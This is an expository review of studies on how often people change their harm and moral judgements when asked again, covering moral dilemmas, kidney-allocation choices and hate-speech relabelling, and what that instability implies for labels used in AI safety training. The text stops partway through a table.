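# How Stable Human Harm Judgements Are Over Time, and What That Means for Safety Training

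## What asking the same person twice can measure

A harm judgement is a person's verdict or rating of how harmful, wrong, unsafe or unacceptable something is. Psychologists collect harm judgements to study morality, online platforms collect them to decide which posts to remove, and AI developers collect them to train models and test their safety. In most of this work, each person judges each case once. When researchers ask again, a fair number of the answers change.

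One such change comes from PRISM, a public collection of scores that people gave to chatbot replies. Someone asked a chatbot whether Kanye West is a good role model, and it gave a neutral answer. The same rater scored that answer 87 out of 100 on one occasion and 54 on another. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on whether such scores reflect real preferences, suggests that the answer could look balanced or evasive depending on what the rater had in mind at the time. The scores measure general preference, of which harm is only one part, but raters make the same kind of judgement when they decide whether a reply about drugs or weapons goes too far.

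Safety training depends on these judgements because a model has no separate measure of harm to learn from. Its developers turn people's answers into the training target, so if a rater would have answered differently a week later, the target would have been different too.

### How a human label reaches a model

The simplest case is a safety classifier, a program that sorts text into categories such as "toxic" and "acceptable". *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual steps. Developers ask several people to label each item according to a policy, then merge their labels into one, for example by majority vote. They train the classifier to reproduce the merged labels and test it on held-back items labelled in the same way. Unstable judgements can therefore distort both what the classifier learns and how its accuracy is measured. The second problem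 also affects chatbot test sets when people decide which replies count as unsafe.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a widely used way of shaping a chatbot's behaviour. Raters compare two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one, or they score a single reply. Developers train a reward model to predict those judgements, then adjust the chatbot so that its replies earn high scores from the reward model. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that, before any averaging starts, the method assumes that the rater has a preference about the reply and that the question captures it.

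*When annotators disagree* describes a common industry practice in which several annotators label the same data and the developer combines their answers by majority vote or into soft labels, which record the spread of answers. Asking the same annotator twice is much rarer. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) searched the main archive of research on language processing, which lists more than 80,000 papers, and found 56 that reported how often annotators agreed with themselves. Many of the 80,000 papers had no labels to repeat, so this small share slightly overstates the neglect. But only one of the 56 dealt with abusive language, while more than half dealt with machine translation.

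### Four parts of a rating

To see what the second question buys, it helps to write a rating as a sum:

rating = item's average + rater's severity + rater's own view of the item + occasion noise

The item's average is the rating that raters in general would give it. Severity is how much harsher or milder this rater is than others across all items. The rater's own view is how far their rating of this item consistently differs from the average, after allowing for severity. For example, a person may be lenient about most insults but strict about insults to religion. Occasion noise is the remaining variation, which depends on when the rater was asked.

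This simplifies a model that *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) adapts from psychology and survey research. Chew and colleagues illustrate the model with two imaginary annotators who each label remarks twice as offensive or not. On "You're being ridiculous", the first annotator says offensive both times and the second says not offensive both times, so they disagree, but each is consistent. On "That's the dumbest thing I've ever heard", the second annotator switches between rounds. On "Oh, that's just perfect", both switch. Chew and colleagues attribute this last case to the ambiguity of the item and give it a separate term. In the four-part sum, an ambiguous item is one with a lot of occasion noise.

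The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein popularised the same division in their book *Noise* (2021). As strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* summarises it, level noise is the difference between people's average responses, pattern noise is the difference in how they respond to specific cases, and occasion noise is variability within one person, such as a radiologist who reads the same mammogram differently on different days. Sibony told McKinsey Quarterly that noise means unwanted variability in professional judgements, as when two doctors give different diagnoses and at least one must be wrong. There may be no such right answer about whether a sarcastic reply is harmful, so it is safer here to use "occasion noise" only to describe variation over time, without assuming a cause.

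One round of labels can't separate a rater's stable view of an item from noise, as an invented example shows. Suppose a comment averages 60 out of 100 for harm. One rater is generally 10 points harsh, but consistently sees this comment as 15 points milder than that harshness would predict, and happens to score it 8 points higher that day. The rater's score is 60 + 10 − 15 + 8 = 63. An analyst can estimate the 60 by averaging over many raters, and the 10 by averaging this rater's scores over many items. That predicts a score of 70 and leaves −7 unexplained. The −7 could be a stable view of −15 with noise of +8, a stable view of −7 with no noise, or noise alone. Hiring another thousand raters doesn't help, because each new pairing of a rater with an item has its own unknown stable view and noise.

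The rater scores the comment again on a day when the noise is −9, and gives it 46. The remainders from the two rounds are −7 and −24. Both include the same stable view, but the noise is different each time. We can learn little from one pair of scores, but over many raters and items, the covariance between first-round and second-round remainders estimates how much the stable views vary, and half the variance of the differences between rounds estimates the variance of the occasion noise.

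*Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* reports the correlations needed to do this with real ratings. When participants rated faces for dominance twice, their first and second answers correlated at 0.62, while the answers of two different participants correlated at only 0.37. If the four-part sum holds, 0.37 is the share of variation in a typical rater's scores that comes from the faces' averages. (Severity drops out because it doesn't affect correlations.) Raters' own stable views account for another 0.62 − 0.37 = 0.25, and occasion noise for the remaining 0.38. For ratings of gender, the two correlations were 0.87 and 0.79, which leaves 0.08 for personal views and 0.13 for noise. Without the second round, an analyst would have known only that 63% of the variation in dominance ratings was not shared, and could not have told how much of it came from stable personal views and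 how much from noise.

Asking twice separates noise from stable views only if the noise in the second answer is independent of the noise in the first. A rater who remembers the first answer may repeat it, noise included, and the noise then looks like a stable view. Abercrombie and colleagues found that most of the papers that made the interval clear had repeated their items within a single session. Only two papers had tested the effect of the delay, and in both of them consistency fell as the interval grew. Over a long gap, people can learn something that changes their view, and that change can then be mistaken for noise. Chew and colleagues also warn that the sources of variation are hard to tell apart with few annotators or few repeats. Their demonstration used a dataset in which four annotators judged 500 pairs of sentences, and again two months later. It found every kind of variation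 the model predicts, but four people are a small sample to generalise from.

### Correlation, agreement, kappa and flip rate

Studies of repeated judgement report their results in several currencies, and the exchange rates between them are poor.

Psychologists mostly use test-retest correlation, which has a maximum of 1 and measures how closely people's answers on one occasion match their answers to the same items on a later one. It tracks relative position, so if every rater became 10 points harsher between sessions, the correlation would still be perfect, although many items might have crossed the line into "harmful". In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people about the same six moral dilemmas 6 to 8 days apart, on a seven-point scale. The overall correlation was 0.66, just below the 0.70 commonly treated as adequate, but 49% of ratings changed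 and 14% crossed the midpoint between "should do it" and "should not".

The correlation can even rank items in the wrong order. The Transplant dilemma had a lower correlation than Footbridge (0.61 against 0.72), yet fewer people changed their ratings of it (30% against 48%) and slightly fewer crossed the midpoint (8% against 10%). This is probably because most people rated Transplant similarly, and when ratings differ so little between people, a few large reversals can lower the correlation.

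Within-person agreement is a simpler measure, the share of items that a rater labels the same way twice. It suits yes-or-no labels, but a rater who calls everything harmless will score 100%. An average can also hide large differences between items. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, 10 participants repeated their comparisons of replies after three days. They preferred the same reply in 68.0% of 75 comparisons, but in only 17 of the 29 (58.6%) where they had first called one reply "slightly better". The numbers are small, but they fit the expectation that close calls are less stable.

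Kappa corrects agreement for luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two sets of labels would match if each kept its proportion of "harmful" and "harmless" but assigned them to items at random. If a rater gives the same label twice to 74.5% of items and calls half the items harmful each time, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.49. If the rater instead calls a fifth of them harmful each time, chance agreement rises to 68% and kappa drops to 0.20, even though the rater switches labels just as often. Kappa can be 0 when two sets of labels match almost completely. In *PairPref* (2026), a test of when chatbots should apply a user's stated preferences, one annotator accepted all 200 pairs of test situations and another accepted 199. Their agreement and chance agreement were both 99.5%, so kappa was 0. The same can happen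 with one person's two sessions. Because harmful items are rare in most collections, kappa is hard to interpret without the raw agreement.

The flip rate tries to get behind all of these to the single answer. Gordon and colleagues define a person's primary label as the one they would give most often if they labelled the same item many times, attentively and with no memory of earlier answers. The flip rate, p, is the probability that any one answer differs from it. For a two-way label, a person can agree with themselves in two ways. Both answers may be primary, with probability (1 − p)², or both may be flips, with probability p². Therefore

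agreement = (1 − p)² + p² = 1 − 2p(1 − p)

and, running it backwards from the observed rate of self-disagreement r,

p = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

Abercrombie and colleagues report 74.5% agreement from an earlier study of hate speech labels. At that level, r is 0.255, √(1 − 2r) is 0.7, and p is 0.15, so roughly one label in seven differs from the one the rater would usually give. A retest doesn't reveal all of these, because in about 2% of cases (0.15²) the rater gives the unusual label both times and looks consistent.

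That 0.15 is correct only if every item is equally hard, which is surely false. Gordon and colleagues expect labels to flip rarely on clear harassment and often on grey-area items, and they estimate p separately for groups of items with similar levels of disagreement between raters. Agreement of 74.5% would also result if people never wavered on 49% of items and answered the other 51% by tossing a coin, but the average flip rate would then be 0.255. For a given level of agreement, the average flip rate is lowest when all items are alike and highest when people are certain about some items and answer the rest at random. The true average could therefore be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.255, and it can't be determined from the agreement figure alone. Raters could be a little careless about every item, or they could be perfectly steady on about half the items and have no primary label at all for the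 rest.

### What a changed answer could mean

Abercrombie and colleagues hoped that comparing the two kinds of agreement would show why labels vary. If raters disagree with one another but each sticks to their own answer, the item is probably subjective. If they also change their own answers, the item is ambiguous or difficult, or the labelling is poor. The idea is sensible, but their own small test did not support it. Two researchers sorted the items into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward, but they found it hard to agree on the categories, which did not predict either kind of agreement.

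Identifying the cause of a flip therefore takes other evidence, and there are at least five candidates. The simplest is error, where the rater misread the item or clicked the wrong box, and more care should bring fewer flips. A rater may instead have no opinion and answer only because an answer is required, which survey researchers call a non-attitude. Or the rater may form an opinion on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. This is a constructed preference, and it should shift with wording and context. A rater may also have changed their mind for a reason. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue that philosophers need not worry about this kind of instability, and an article on *Noise* in Social Science Space likewise distinguishes a fingerprint analyst who wavers over the same print from one who has received new information. The last possibility is moral indeterminacy, where there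 is no fact about whether the act is harmful enough to count, and even a careful, well-informed rater could keep switching indefinitely.

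## Experiments that repeat the same moral question

Moral psychologists can control a repeated question more tightly than most people who collect labels. They write a short story, ask people whether a character in it should do something, and ask the same people again days or weeks later. Because the story stays the same, any change in a person's answer must come from the person or their circumstances.

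### Six dilemmas, three times

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study used sacrificial dilemmas, in which a character can save several people only by causing someone's death. *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, Rehren's 2020 master's thesis on the same data, gives their full wording. In Gas, poisonous gas is leaking into a room with five workers, and a visitor can push a switch that sends it into a room with one. In Transplant, a surgeon can kill a healthy patient and use the organs to save five others. In Baby, a mother hiding from soldiers can smother her crying baby or let the soldiers find and kill everyone in the cellar. Half the ratings changed within about a week, and 14% crossed the midpoint of the seven-point scale, 4, which meant "Neither".

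The researchers recruited 461 people, nearly all of them British, through the online panel Prolific. After excluding those who failed an attention check or didn't come back, they had two rounds of answers from 288 people and, from 241 of those, a third round given 6 to 8 days after the second. The researchers changed the characters' names between rounds so that fewer people would recognise the stories.

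Ratings that crossed the midpoint moved by 3.56 points on average, though a move from 3 to 5 would have been enough, so many of these people weren't just switching between ratings close to the middle. Another 11% of ratings moved onto or off "Neither". Altogether, about a quarter of verdicts changed between "should", "should not" and "neither" in a week. Of the ratings that changed but stayed on the same side of the midpoint, only 45% became more extreme. Growing confidence would have pushed second ratings towards the ends of the scale, so it doesn't explain the changes either.

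Answers were slightly steadier between the second and third rounds. The mean correlation was 0.74, while 43% of ratings changed and 12% crossed the midpoint. People may have settled into a view by then, or remembered more of their earlier answers.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also report that 46% of people never crossed the midpoint on any of the six dilemmas in the first two rounds. That sounds as if nearly half of people have firm moral judgements, but luck can produce almost the same figure. Suppose that everyone had an equal chance of crossing on a given dilemma, matching the rate the researchers observed for it (from 8% on Transplant to 20% on Gas). The chance of getting through all six without crossing would be

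0.84 × 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.92 × 0.84 × 0.88 = 0.41

So 41% of people would look perfectly steady even if nobody was steadier than anyone else. Only about 5% crossed on three or more dilemmas. The instability was spread thinly over most of the sample, so dropping a few erratic people wouldn't have removed much of it.

### Did people change their minds for reasons?

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong looked in three ways for signs that people had thought the dilemmas over and changed their minds.

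They first checked whether changes lasted, since a change of mind made for a reason generally should. People who had crossed the midpoint on a dilemma between the first and second rounds had about five times the odds of crossing it between the second and third as people who had not. A second crossing returns a person to the side they started on.

Rehren's thesis has a related result that allows a rough estimate of how much of the change was temporary. Ratings that rose in one interval tended to fall in the other, with a regression coefficient of −0.39. Let N be the variance of the occasion noise in a single rating, and L the variance of lasting changes of view over the interval. The noise in the second round raises one difference and lowers the other by the same amount, so we should expect

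coefficient = −N / (2N + L)

The coefficient would be −0.5 if every change was noise (L = 0) and 0 if every change lasted (N = 0). A value of −0.39 implies that noise makes up 2 × 0.39 = 78% of the variance in rating changes, and lasting change the other 22%. This assumes that the noise is independent and equally large in each round, and that lasting changes are unrelated to one another. Some lasting changes may also have come from something other than reasoning.

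The second test asked whether reflective people changed more. Participants completed short questionnaires on open-mindedness and enjoyment of thinking, and took the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. None of the three measures predicted whether ratings changed. Two were weakly related to whether ratings crossed the midpoint, but in opposite directions. I would not expect a strong relationship anyway, because reflective people may have thought the question through the first time.

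Finally, the researchers asked people whether they had thought about the stories or discussed them outside the study. Nearly half (46.5%) had, and 16.2% said that they had changed their mind about at least one story as a result. In the first interval, these people changed their ratings about as often as everyone else, accounting for 16.7% of the changes.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong acknowledge that people are often wrong about their own reasoning, and that their scale for measuring enjoyment of thinking had poor internal consistency. Rehren adds that the tests of lasting change and open-mindedness could have supported the idea of reasoned change but can't rule it out, because someone might change for a good reason one week and find a better reason to change back the next. A stronger experiment would give some people arguments against their first answer between rounds and see whether they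 changed more than the others. The study also didn't test passing influences such as tiredness, mood or alcohol. The persistence result is still considerable evidence against reasoned change, because many people would have had to reason their way to a new answer and then back again to produce it.

### The same correlation from a different calculation

An earlier study, *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?* (Helzer, Fleeson and colleagues, 2017), seems to have found exactly the same level of stability. It tested 122 adults in two sessions at least 8 days apart. Participants said yes or no to five actions in sacrificial dilemmas, and the correlation between sessions was 0.66. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also found 0.66, and describe their result as a replication.

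Helzer and colleagues averaged each person's answers over the dilemmas and then correlated the averages, while Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong correlated the ratings of each dilemma separately and then averaged the six correlations. A person's average is usually steadier than their single answers because some of the noise cancels out, so if the averages correlate at 0.66, single answers probably correlate less strongly.

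How much less stable a single answer is than the five-dilemma average depends on what the dilemmas have in common. If people's answers to all five reflected one general tendency, a correlation of 0.66 for the average would imply a correlation of only 0.66 / (5 − 4 × 0.66) = 0.28 for single answers. If the answers had nothing in common, the single-answer correlation would also be 0.66. The true figure is probably between the two, provided that the noise on one dilemma is independent of the noise on the next. Helzer and colleagues wanted to know whether people have lasting moral leanings, and the average is a sensible measure of that. It is a much weaker guide to whether someone will give the same verdict on a particular case, which is what a label records.

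### Questionnaires and longer gaps

Sacrificial dilemmas are designed to be hard, and Rehren expected them to produce less stable answers than ordinary moral statements. To test this, Rehren compared the dilemmas with two questionnaires. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire asks people how far they agree with statements about harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, such as whether hurting a defenceless animal is one of the worst things a person can do. The Morality-as-Cooperation Questionnaire covers seven areas, including family, property and returning favours.

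| Questionnaire and sample | Gap between sessions | Correlations across moral areas |
|---|---|---|
| Moral Foundations, 123 students | 37 days on average | 0.68 to 0.82 |
| Moral Foundations, 137 adults | one month | 0.46 to 0.75 |
| Moral Foundations, 127 people | about 2.5 years | 0.68 to 0.73 |
| Moral Foundations, the same 127 people | about one year | 0.73 to 0.83 |
| Morality-as-Cooperation, 137 adults | one month | 0.66 to 0.87 |

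The dilemmas ranged from 0.55 to 0.74 in the first interval, broadly similar to the other measures. Older instruments vary just as widely. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite retest correlations of 0.44 for the Moral Judgment Interview and 0.72 for the short form of the Sociomoral Reflection Measure, which both score moral reasoning.

The length of the gap seems to make little difference. Rehren reanalysed the data from the 127 people and found that between 13% and 20% of answers changed sides over 2.5 years, depending on the moral area. For statements about harm it was 13%. For the dilemmas, it was already 14% after a week. Steady drift would produce far more change over 2.5 years than over a week, so most of the instability seems to be there from the start, while the underlying views seem to move slowly. The reversion coefficient for the questionnaire, −0.32, also fits this. By the calculation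 above, it makes 64% of the change temporary, compared with 78% for the dilemmas.

This comparison is rough because different people answered different questions. None of the studies compared here asked one sample about the same items after a day, a month and a year. The questionnaire results, like those from the dilemmas, show that a high correlation doesn't guarantee stable answers. Statements about purity had the highest correlation in every sample, but in the long-running sample they also had the largest share of answers that changed sides.

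Attitudes may be more stable when people see them as based on morality. Luttrell and Togans (2021) found this pattern across five longitudinal studies covering 19 topics. It held after they allowed for people's certainty, knowledge and sense of the topic's importance, although the size of the effect varied by topic. By contrast, a Carnegie Mellon University summary of research on tweets about COVID-19 vaccines links moral language to less stable views, except in tweets about protecting others or standing by one's group, which went with steadier positions.

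Both findings can be true. People who tell a researcher that their view is moral are describing it, while people who use moral language in a tweet may be arguing or trying to settle their own doubts. But Luttrell and Togans studied attitudes to whole topics, and someone can be sure that cruelty is wrong yet waver over whether a particular joke is cruel.

### Choosing who gets the kidney

Two or three answers per person can't show whether someone wavers a little or has no settled answer. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) collected up to twenty answers per person to the same question. They described two imaginary patients who needed a kidney and asked which should get the only one available. Participants could take part in ten sessions over two weeks, with 60 pairs of patients in each. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, once in Study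 One and twice in Study Two. The researchers swapped the patients' left and right positions and shuffled the order of their features, which made it harder to recognise a pair or answer out of habit.

Three of the repeated pairs were meant to be easy and three controversial. In one controversial pair from Study Two, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, had waited five years, had an elderly dependant and was underweight. The second would gain 20 years and could work twice as many hours, but had waited only three years, had no dependants and was obese.

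Stability here means the share of times a person chose the patient they chose more often in a given pair. In Study Two, which had 52 usable participants, stability was between 99.0% and 99.6% for the easy pairs and between 85.8% and 87.9% for the controversial ones. Only five participants were perfectly stable on all six pairs. Study One had 19 usable participants and used simpler patient descriptions. Stability on its three harder pairs was between 89.7% and 95.3%, higher than on the controversial pairs in Study Two.

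These percentages make people look more consistent than they are, because the score can't fall below 50% and chance usually lifts it higher. Someone who answered each time by tossing a coin usually wouldn't get exactly five heads in ten tosses, and whichever side came up more often would count as their "stable" choice. On average, they would score 62% over ten repeats and 59% over twenty. The useful range for Study Two is therefore about 59% to 100%, and a score of 86% is roughly two-thirds of the way up that range.

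At 86% stability, more than 14% of answers would change on a retest. If each answer has a 14% chance of departing from the person's usual one, two answers differ 2 × 0.86 × 0.14 = 24% of the time. The average is somewhat lower because some participants were much steadier than others. Using the spread that Boerstler and colleagues report, two answers from the same person to a controversial pair would differ about one time in five.

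The individual scores in Study Two can't be explained just by everyone being slightly unreliable, or just by some people having no usual answer. On each controversial pair, between 15 and 23 people never changed their choice, while eight or nine scored below 70%, where most people choosing by coin flip would land. The rest were in between. An analyst who assumes a single flip rate for everyone will therefore misdescribe most of the sample.

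Even on the pair described above, where answers split 53% to 47% across the sample, individuals were 86% stable. If everyone had been guessing, the split would have been much the same, but individual stability would have been near 59%. Most of the disagreement was between people with fairly steady views.

### Models fitted to a single session

The repeated pairs cover only six cases, so Boerstler and colleagues also looked for changes in each person's overall way of deciding. They fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session and used it to predict that person's choice for every possible pair of patients. If someone decides the same way every day, models from different sessions should mostly predict the same choices.

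In Study Two, two models of the same person agreed on 79.6% of pairs. Some of the disagreement comes from model error, because a model fitted to about 60 answers will make mistakes even about a perfectly consistent person. To measure this error, the researchers simulated a participant who always gave the kidney to the patient who had waited longer and broke ties by dependants, years gained, obesity and working hours, in that order. Models fitted to this participant's sessions agreed on only 88.6% of pairs. Model error alone therefore produced about 11 points of disagreement, more than half of the roughly 20 points found in real people.

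Boerstler and colleagues take the remaining 9 points as evidence that people change how they decide from session to session. I think this goes too far, because a person who always gives the features the same weight but sometimes makes a mistake or wavers over a close call would also produce a shortfall. The imaginary participant is also easy to model, because waiting time alone determines its choice in about three-quarters of random pairs. A real person who consistently weighs all five features might be harder to model, in which case 88.6% is too high a standard.

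The researchers were surprised that models of different people agreed on 73.4% of pairs, only about 6 points less often than two models of the same person. But they fitted the models of different people to all of each person's sessions, so those models had far more data and less fitting error. With equal amounts of data, the gap would probably have been wider.

### Are close calls really less stable?

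Boerstler and colleagues considered three explanations for the changed answers. One was haste, but excluding quick answers did not improve stability in Study Two, and on the controversial pairs people took longer over their unusual answers than over their usual ones (a mean of 13.7 seconds versus 9.1 on the pair described above). Another was that people had too many features to compare, but people were 99% stable on an easy pair that differed on all five features, as the controversial pairs did.

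That left difficulty in the sense of a close call. The researchers used a standard method, the Bradley-Terry model, to estimate how much weight each person gave to each feature:

log odds of choosing A over B = sum of weight × (A's value − B's value)

The sum measures how large a gap the person sees between the two patients, and a sum near zero means the choice is close. On the controversial pairs, people's answers were more stable when the gap was larger (a correlation of 0.43).

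Part of this link comes from how Boerstler and colleagues estimated the weights. They used all of a person's answers, and in Study Two about a fifth of those were answers to the repeated pairs. Choosing each patient ten times out of twenty would narrow the estimated gap between them, while choosing the same patient every time would widen it. The gap therefore partly measures the same thing as the stability score, although the many other pairs also shape the weights.

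*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by the same group, removes this problem by estimating each person's weights only from pairs that weren't repeated. It analysed 404 people who completed three to five sessions, usually about two days apart. Participants changed their answers to repeated pairs between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. Even with weights estimated this way, people were less stable on pairs whose two options were nearly equal under their own weights.

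A subtler version of the problem remains. The method gives smaller weights to people who answer erratically, because no feature predicts their choices well, and smaller weights make every case look close. Boerstler and colleagues dealt with this by rescaling everyone's weights to the same overall size, but the later paper's formula has no such step. Each study therefore guards against one source of circularity but not the other.

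The best evidence comes from Keswani and colleagues, who designed their repeated pairs to contain more or less conflict, so the result doesn't depend on estimated weights. In two pairs, one feature favoured one patient and seven favoured the other. In two more, two features favoured each patient and the remaining four were equal. In the last two, four features favoured each patient. People answered clearly more consistently on the one-against-seven pairs. Those pairs also differed on more features than the two-against-two pairs, so the inconsistency came from conflict between features rather than the amount of information. Together with the contrast between easy and controversial pairs in the earlier study, this is good reason to believe that close calls are less stable. It is much less certain how steeply stability falls as a case gets closer.

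It is also unclear why people change their answers. Keswani and colleagues divided participants by the stability of their answers and of the models fitted to their sessions. Those with stable answers tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. They might have been working out what they cared about, or getting tired and taking shortcuts. Those who were unstable on both measures seemed to keep changing how much weight they gave each feature. But the researchers measured this by adding up squared changes from session to session, a total that cannot fall, and weights estimated from a limited number of erratic answers would vary even if the person's values stayed the same. The researchers conclude that choices alone can't show why someone changed, and that future studies should also collect people's reasons.

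As Boerstler and colleagues point out, someone who thinks two patients are equally deserving can choose a different one each time without changing strategy. The kidney studies gave participants no way to say that the patients were equally deserving, whereas the dilemma study offered "Neither" as an answer. A labelling task that allows only "harmful" or "harmless" has the same limitation as the kidney studies.

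The questions a person has just been asked can also affect their judgement. In *Stability and Shift in Repeated Moral Judgments*, Faiciuc (2025) gave 179 people a bridge dilemma repeatedly while raising and then lowering the number of lives at stake. Most gave the same answer throughout. The other 24.6% either changed their answer at some threshold or showed hysteresis, meaning their answer at a given number depended on whether the numbers were going up or down. Only hysteresis is a form of instability, since a person can consistently refuse to sacrifice someone to save five people but agree to do it to save five hundred. The conference abstract doesn't separate the two groups.

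### What people do when they can reconsider

In all these studies, researchers repeat the question and count the changes, but they don't show people their earlier answers or invite them to resolve conflicts between them. *Fallible but improvable* (2026) describes an experiment that comes closer to doing so. Its 1,313 participants used a six-point scale to judge five pairs of cases that were morally equivalent but presented differently. The researchers counted any difference in ratings within a pair as an inconsistency. By that strict standard, 62% of pairs were inconsistent at first, although the typical gap was under two points.

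Participants then judged the cases again. They removed 46% of the inconsistencies, reduced 17%, left 30% unchanged and made 7% worse.

The overall inconsistency score fell from 5.16 to 3.16 out of a possible 25, and chance alone should have left it about the same, so people did become more consistent. If the first answers were noisy, some inconsistencies would have shrunk by luck, but new ones would also have appeared among the pairs that had been consistent, and the score covers both kinds of pair.

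Participants removed more inconsistencies when they saw both cases of a pair together. A group that judged the cases one at a time again removed 38% of the inconsistencies, while a group that saw both cases on one screen removed 52%. A third group first reviewed their own earlier answers and said whether these were consistent, then saw the cases together. They removed 51%, so the extra step added little. Their overall score fall was larger than the second group's, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Some people recognised an inconsistency and left it in place, while others removed one they had never acknowledged. People may also be poor judges of their own consistency. Luptakova, Galizzi and colleagues (2025), in *Do people better recognize inconsistencies in others' moral judgments than their own?*, found in two experiments that people spot inconsistency more readily in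 others' moral judgements than in their own.

This experiment looked at conflicts between answers to two versions of a case, and the second answers came soon after the first, so it measured something slightly different from stability over time. It is still relevant to how much a single label can tell us, because if people make their answers more consistent as soon as they see two similar cases side by side, then some answers to one-off questions are first attempts that people would correct. But consistent answers aren't necessarily better, since a participant can make two ratings agree by changing the more thoughtful one, or may just want to look consistent to the researcher. More than half of the original inconsistencies also remained at least in part.

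### How far the stories can stand in for real judgements

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong take seriously the possibility that online participants weren't paying attention. They cite critics who argue that people don't engage with such stories as they would with a real decision. The kidney experiments provide some evidence that participants were paying attention. People who picked patients at random would have done so on the easy pairs too, but stability on those pairs was about 99%. Participants in Study Two also had to confirm each choice, and they went back in fewer than 2% of cases, so wrong clicks can't explain much of the instability.

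This doesn't fully rule out carelessness. A participant who glances at one or two features will choose the same patient every time in a lopsided pair, because nearly every feature favours that patient, but will sometimes switch in a balanced one. However, unusual answers were slow, and they should have been quick if skimming were the main cause.

People who stay in these studies are probably more conscientious than average. Only 404 of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks in the larger kidney study completed three sessions, and Boerstler and colleagues analysed 52 of their 82 recruits in Study Two. Busier or less careful people might well give less stable judgements, and paid labellers may include more of them.

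A bigger obstacle is that nearly all the cases concern who should live or die, and participants know that no one's life depends on their answers. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong note that their results may not carry over to lesser harms such as insults or damage to property. Boerstler and colleagues similarly note that theirs may not carry over to doctors and patients, who have a stake in who gets a kidney. Real consequences could make judgements more stable, because people would think harder, or less stable, because pressure and emotion would vary more from day to day. The experiments don't show which. Participants also choose their own standard of judgement, whereas people who label hate speech or unsafe chatbot replies usually have written guidelines, which may settle some close calls and create others.

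## Relabelling hate speech and unsafe chatbot replies

When researchers asked crowdworkers to label the same texts twice, about a quarter of the labels changed, roughly the same as the share of verdicts on sacrificial dilemmas that changed in a week. We might expect labels to be steadier than those verdicts, because most of what a content labeller reads is less agonising than a sacrificial dilemma, and many comments are plainly abusive or plainly harmless.

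### Hateful or not, two weeks later

Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023), in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, recruited 30 native German speakers who were also fluent in English. Each rater labelled 96 texts as hateful or not, half in English and half in German, with only a one-sentence definition and two examples as guidance. Two to eight weeks later, they labelled the same texts again, half of them now in the other language. Twenty-eight people finished, and the researchers analysed the 22 who also correctly labelled every clearly hateful post included as an attention check.

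These raters gave 74.5% of the texts the same label both times (a kappa of 0.49). Two different raters agreed on 64.2%, so a rater was only about 10 percentage points more likely to repeat their own earlier label than to match another rater's.

The researchers expected labels to be less stable when the language changed, because bilingual people tend to find swearwords weaker in their second language. Instead, agreement was slightly higher when the language changed (76.9%) than when it stayed the same (72.3%). This also suggests that raters were not just repeating labels they remembered. Translated texts are harder to recognise, so memory should have led to higher agreement on the same-language texts.

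Individual raters' agreement with themselves ranged from 20.0% to 91.6%. The lowest figure is odd, because tossing a coin would give about 50%. A rater could score that low by calling nearly everything hateful in one round and almost nothing in the other. Mixing up the two buttons in one round could also explain it, but this rater passed the attention checks in both. Without this rater, the average rises to 77.1%.

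The majority label was more stable than the individual labels because some of the individual changes cancelled out. It still changed for 11.6% of the texts, even with 22 people voting, and most datasets use far fewer. The majority also matched the original dataset's labels on only 71.7% of the texts, although the two people who made those labels had agreed with each other almost perfectly.

### Why the ConvAbuse raters were steadier

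*ConvAbuse* (Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Rieser, 2021) asked eight gender studies students to label what people said to three conversational AI systems. The students first worked through three batches of 100 examples, discussing their disagreements while the researchers revised the labelling scheme. They later relabelled 10% of the data, and within-person agreement was high, with a kappa of 0.89. When Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran looked for a task to compare with their own, they knew of no other similar one that reported within-person agreement.

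About a fifth of the labels in ConvAbuse were "abusive". If that also holds for the relabelled part, a kappa of 0.89 means the students repeated their own label about 96% of the time, about 22 percentage points more often than the bilingual crowdworkers.

The time between labellings may matter as much as expertise and supervision, the more obvious explanations. Cercas Curry and colleagues don't say how long the students waited. If they relabelled the examples in the same sitting, memory could explain much of the difference. In the two language-processing papers where consistency fell with delay, the gaps ranged from a few minutes to a few days in one and from one week to a month in the other, though neither dealt with abuse. The bilingual study found no further decline between two and eight weeks, but it had only 22 people spread over that range and nobody who waited less than two weeks.

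The chatbot texts may also have been easier to label. The students agreed with one another far more than the crowdworkers did (0.69 against 0.28, on two measures similar to kappa). Insults aimed at a chatbot are usually short and blunt, and the students could see what came before them. Many of the texts in the bilingual study required knowledge of political events.

But easy texts can't be the whole explanation. The students also labelled abuse as explicit or implicit, and they agreed with one another on this no better than the crowdworkers had about hatefulness (0.26). Yet their agreement with themselves was 0.72, well above the crowdworkers' 0.49. That points to expertise, supervision or memory, which can't be separated using the published figures. To separate them, researchers would have to give the same posts to trained and untrained raters and vary the time between ratings within each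 group.

### A grid for telling opinion from confusion

Abercrombie and colleagues returned to the question in their 2025 study, whose literature review found 56 papers reporting within-person agreement, less than 0.07% of the field's papers. None of them discussed the possibility that a rater's inconsistency might be informative in itself. *Who and What?* (2026), an analysis of why offensive-language labels vary, still lists within-person agreement and the order of items among its omissions.

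For their own experiment, Abercrombie and colleagues chose 50 items from each of four datasets and had 16 American crowdworkers label them twice, two weeks apart.

| Task | Two raters agree | One rater agrees with themselves |
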